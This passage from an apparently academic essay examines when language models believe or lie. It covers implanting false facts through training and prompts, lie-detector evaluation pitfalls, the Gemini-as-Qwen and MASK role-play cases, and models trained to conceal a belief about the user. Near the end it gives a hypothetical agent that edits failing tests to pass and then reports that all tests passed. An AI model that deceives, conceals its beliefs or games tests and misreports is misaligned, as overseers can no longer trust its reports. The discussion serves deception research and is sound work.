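The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Neither "it believes the cube law" nor "it believes the square law" predicts both results. An interpretationist could attribute a different belief to each setting. Schwitzgebel has argued that people are often in between believing something and not believing it, like someone who sincerely affirms a principle but regularly acts against it, and he could say the same of the model. A representationalist would ask whether one state produces the solutions and another the criticism, or whether the model represents the square law throughout and has only learned a habit of using the cube law in physics problems. Slocum and colleagues' experiments don't settle this, but interventions during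 each task might.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to reproduce the effect of training with a prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each document's fact before it in a marked part of the prompt. They then put a new fact in that part and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When a user pushed back, the model gave up the fact more often than models trained on documents about that fact.

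The researchers looked for hidden disbelief by translating the model's middle-layer activations into words and measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, they appeared no more strongly for false facts than for true ones. This is evidence against the trained model privately rejecting what it says. It is weaker evidence that the model believes what it says, since a model writing a story might not represent the story's contents as false either.

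Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on facts without citing the prompt. This raised its scores on some tests but, as they acknowledge, made those scores harder to trust. The reward encourages any process that produces the right answers, including a well-hidden habit of going along with the prompt, so a model without the belief is more likely to pass.

### When a false statement is a lie

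A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Strategic deception, the main concern of Smith and colleagues, also requires the speaker to be trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies and of honest statements, so they have to know what the model believed in each. A common shortcut is to treat what the model says in one conversation as what it believes in another, and count a contradiction as a lie.

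Smith and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and under normal circumstances they found it very difficult to get it to say anything else. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its answer was an honest mistake.

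Another explanation is that Gemini obeys its system prompt and treats only "pretend" as the start of a game that it may stop playing. Smith and colleagues reject this partly because of the difference between the two prompts, but an obedient model could show that difference too. A useful test would give the model a task that depends on its identity, such as reporting a fault in itself to the company that made it. If it wrote to Google while telling the user that it was Qwen, the evidence that it was lying would be much stronger.

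They contrast this with MASK, a set of prompts that researchers use to measure how often models lie. In one, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini's reply narrated its own posture and steady voice, and on prompts from this set it almost always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. Its false statement may therefore have been only part of the role. Prompts seem to change a model's belief in some cases and only lead it to play a role in others. Which of these happens may depend on plausibility, as with implanted facts, since several models judged the Qwen prompt far more plausible than those in MASK.

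Labelling errors can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose researchers label 100 statements as lies because each contradicts what the model said elsewhere, but in 30 cases the prompt had changed the model's belief. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 70 and score 70%, while a detector that responded only to contradictions would flag all 100 and score 100%.

Smith and colleagues argue that implanting a belief and then training the model to deny it would not avoid the problem, because researchers would still have to check that the implant had worked, as Slocum and colleagues did, and the training to deny it would remove some of the evidence. The most promising cases are beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. For example, other researchers have trained models to believe that the user is a man or a woman and not to reveal this directly, and the belief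 still influences the models' other replies.

The choice between the two standards also affects what a detector could find. Smith and colleagues side with Dennett and hold that an inner representation may be sufficient for belief but is not necessary. It follows that a model could lie without any single state that marks its statement as false, just as a chess program can often play a certain kind of attack without having a feature for it. A probe trained on some lies of this kind might miss the rest. For a representationalist, every lie involves a state with the relevant content, so there is always something for a probe to find. But a researcher who used a probe to establish what the model believed would still need other evidence that the probe was right.

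Better behavioural evidence could help both sides. Smith and colleagues note that a model that only converses can contradict itself, but it takes no separate actions that would show which statement it believes. An agent that works on software does take such actions. If it edits failing tests so that they pass, then reports that the program passed all its tests, the edits are evidence that it knew the report was misleading.
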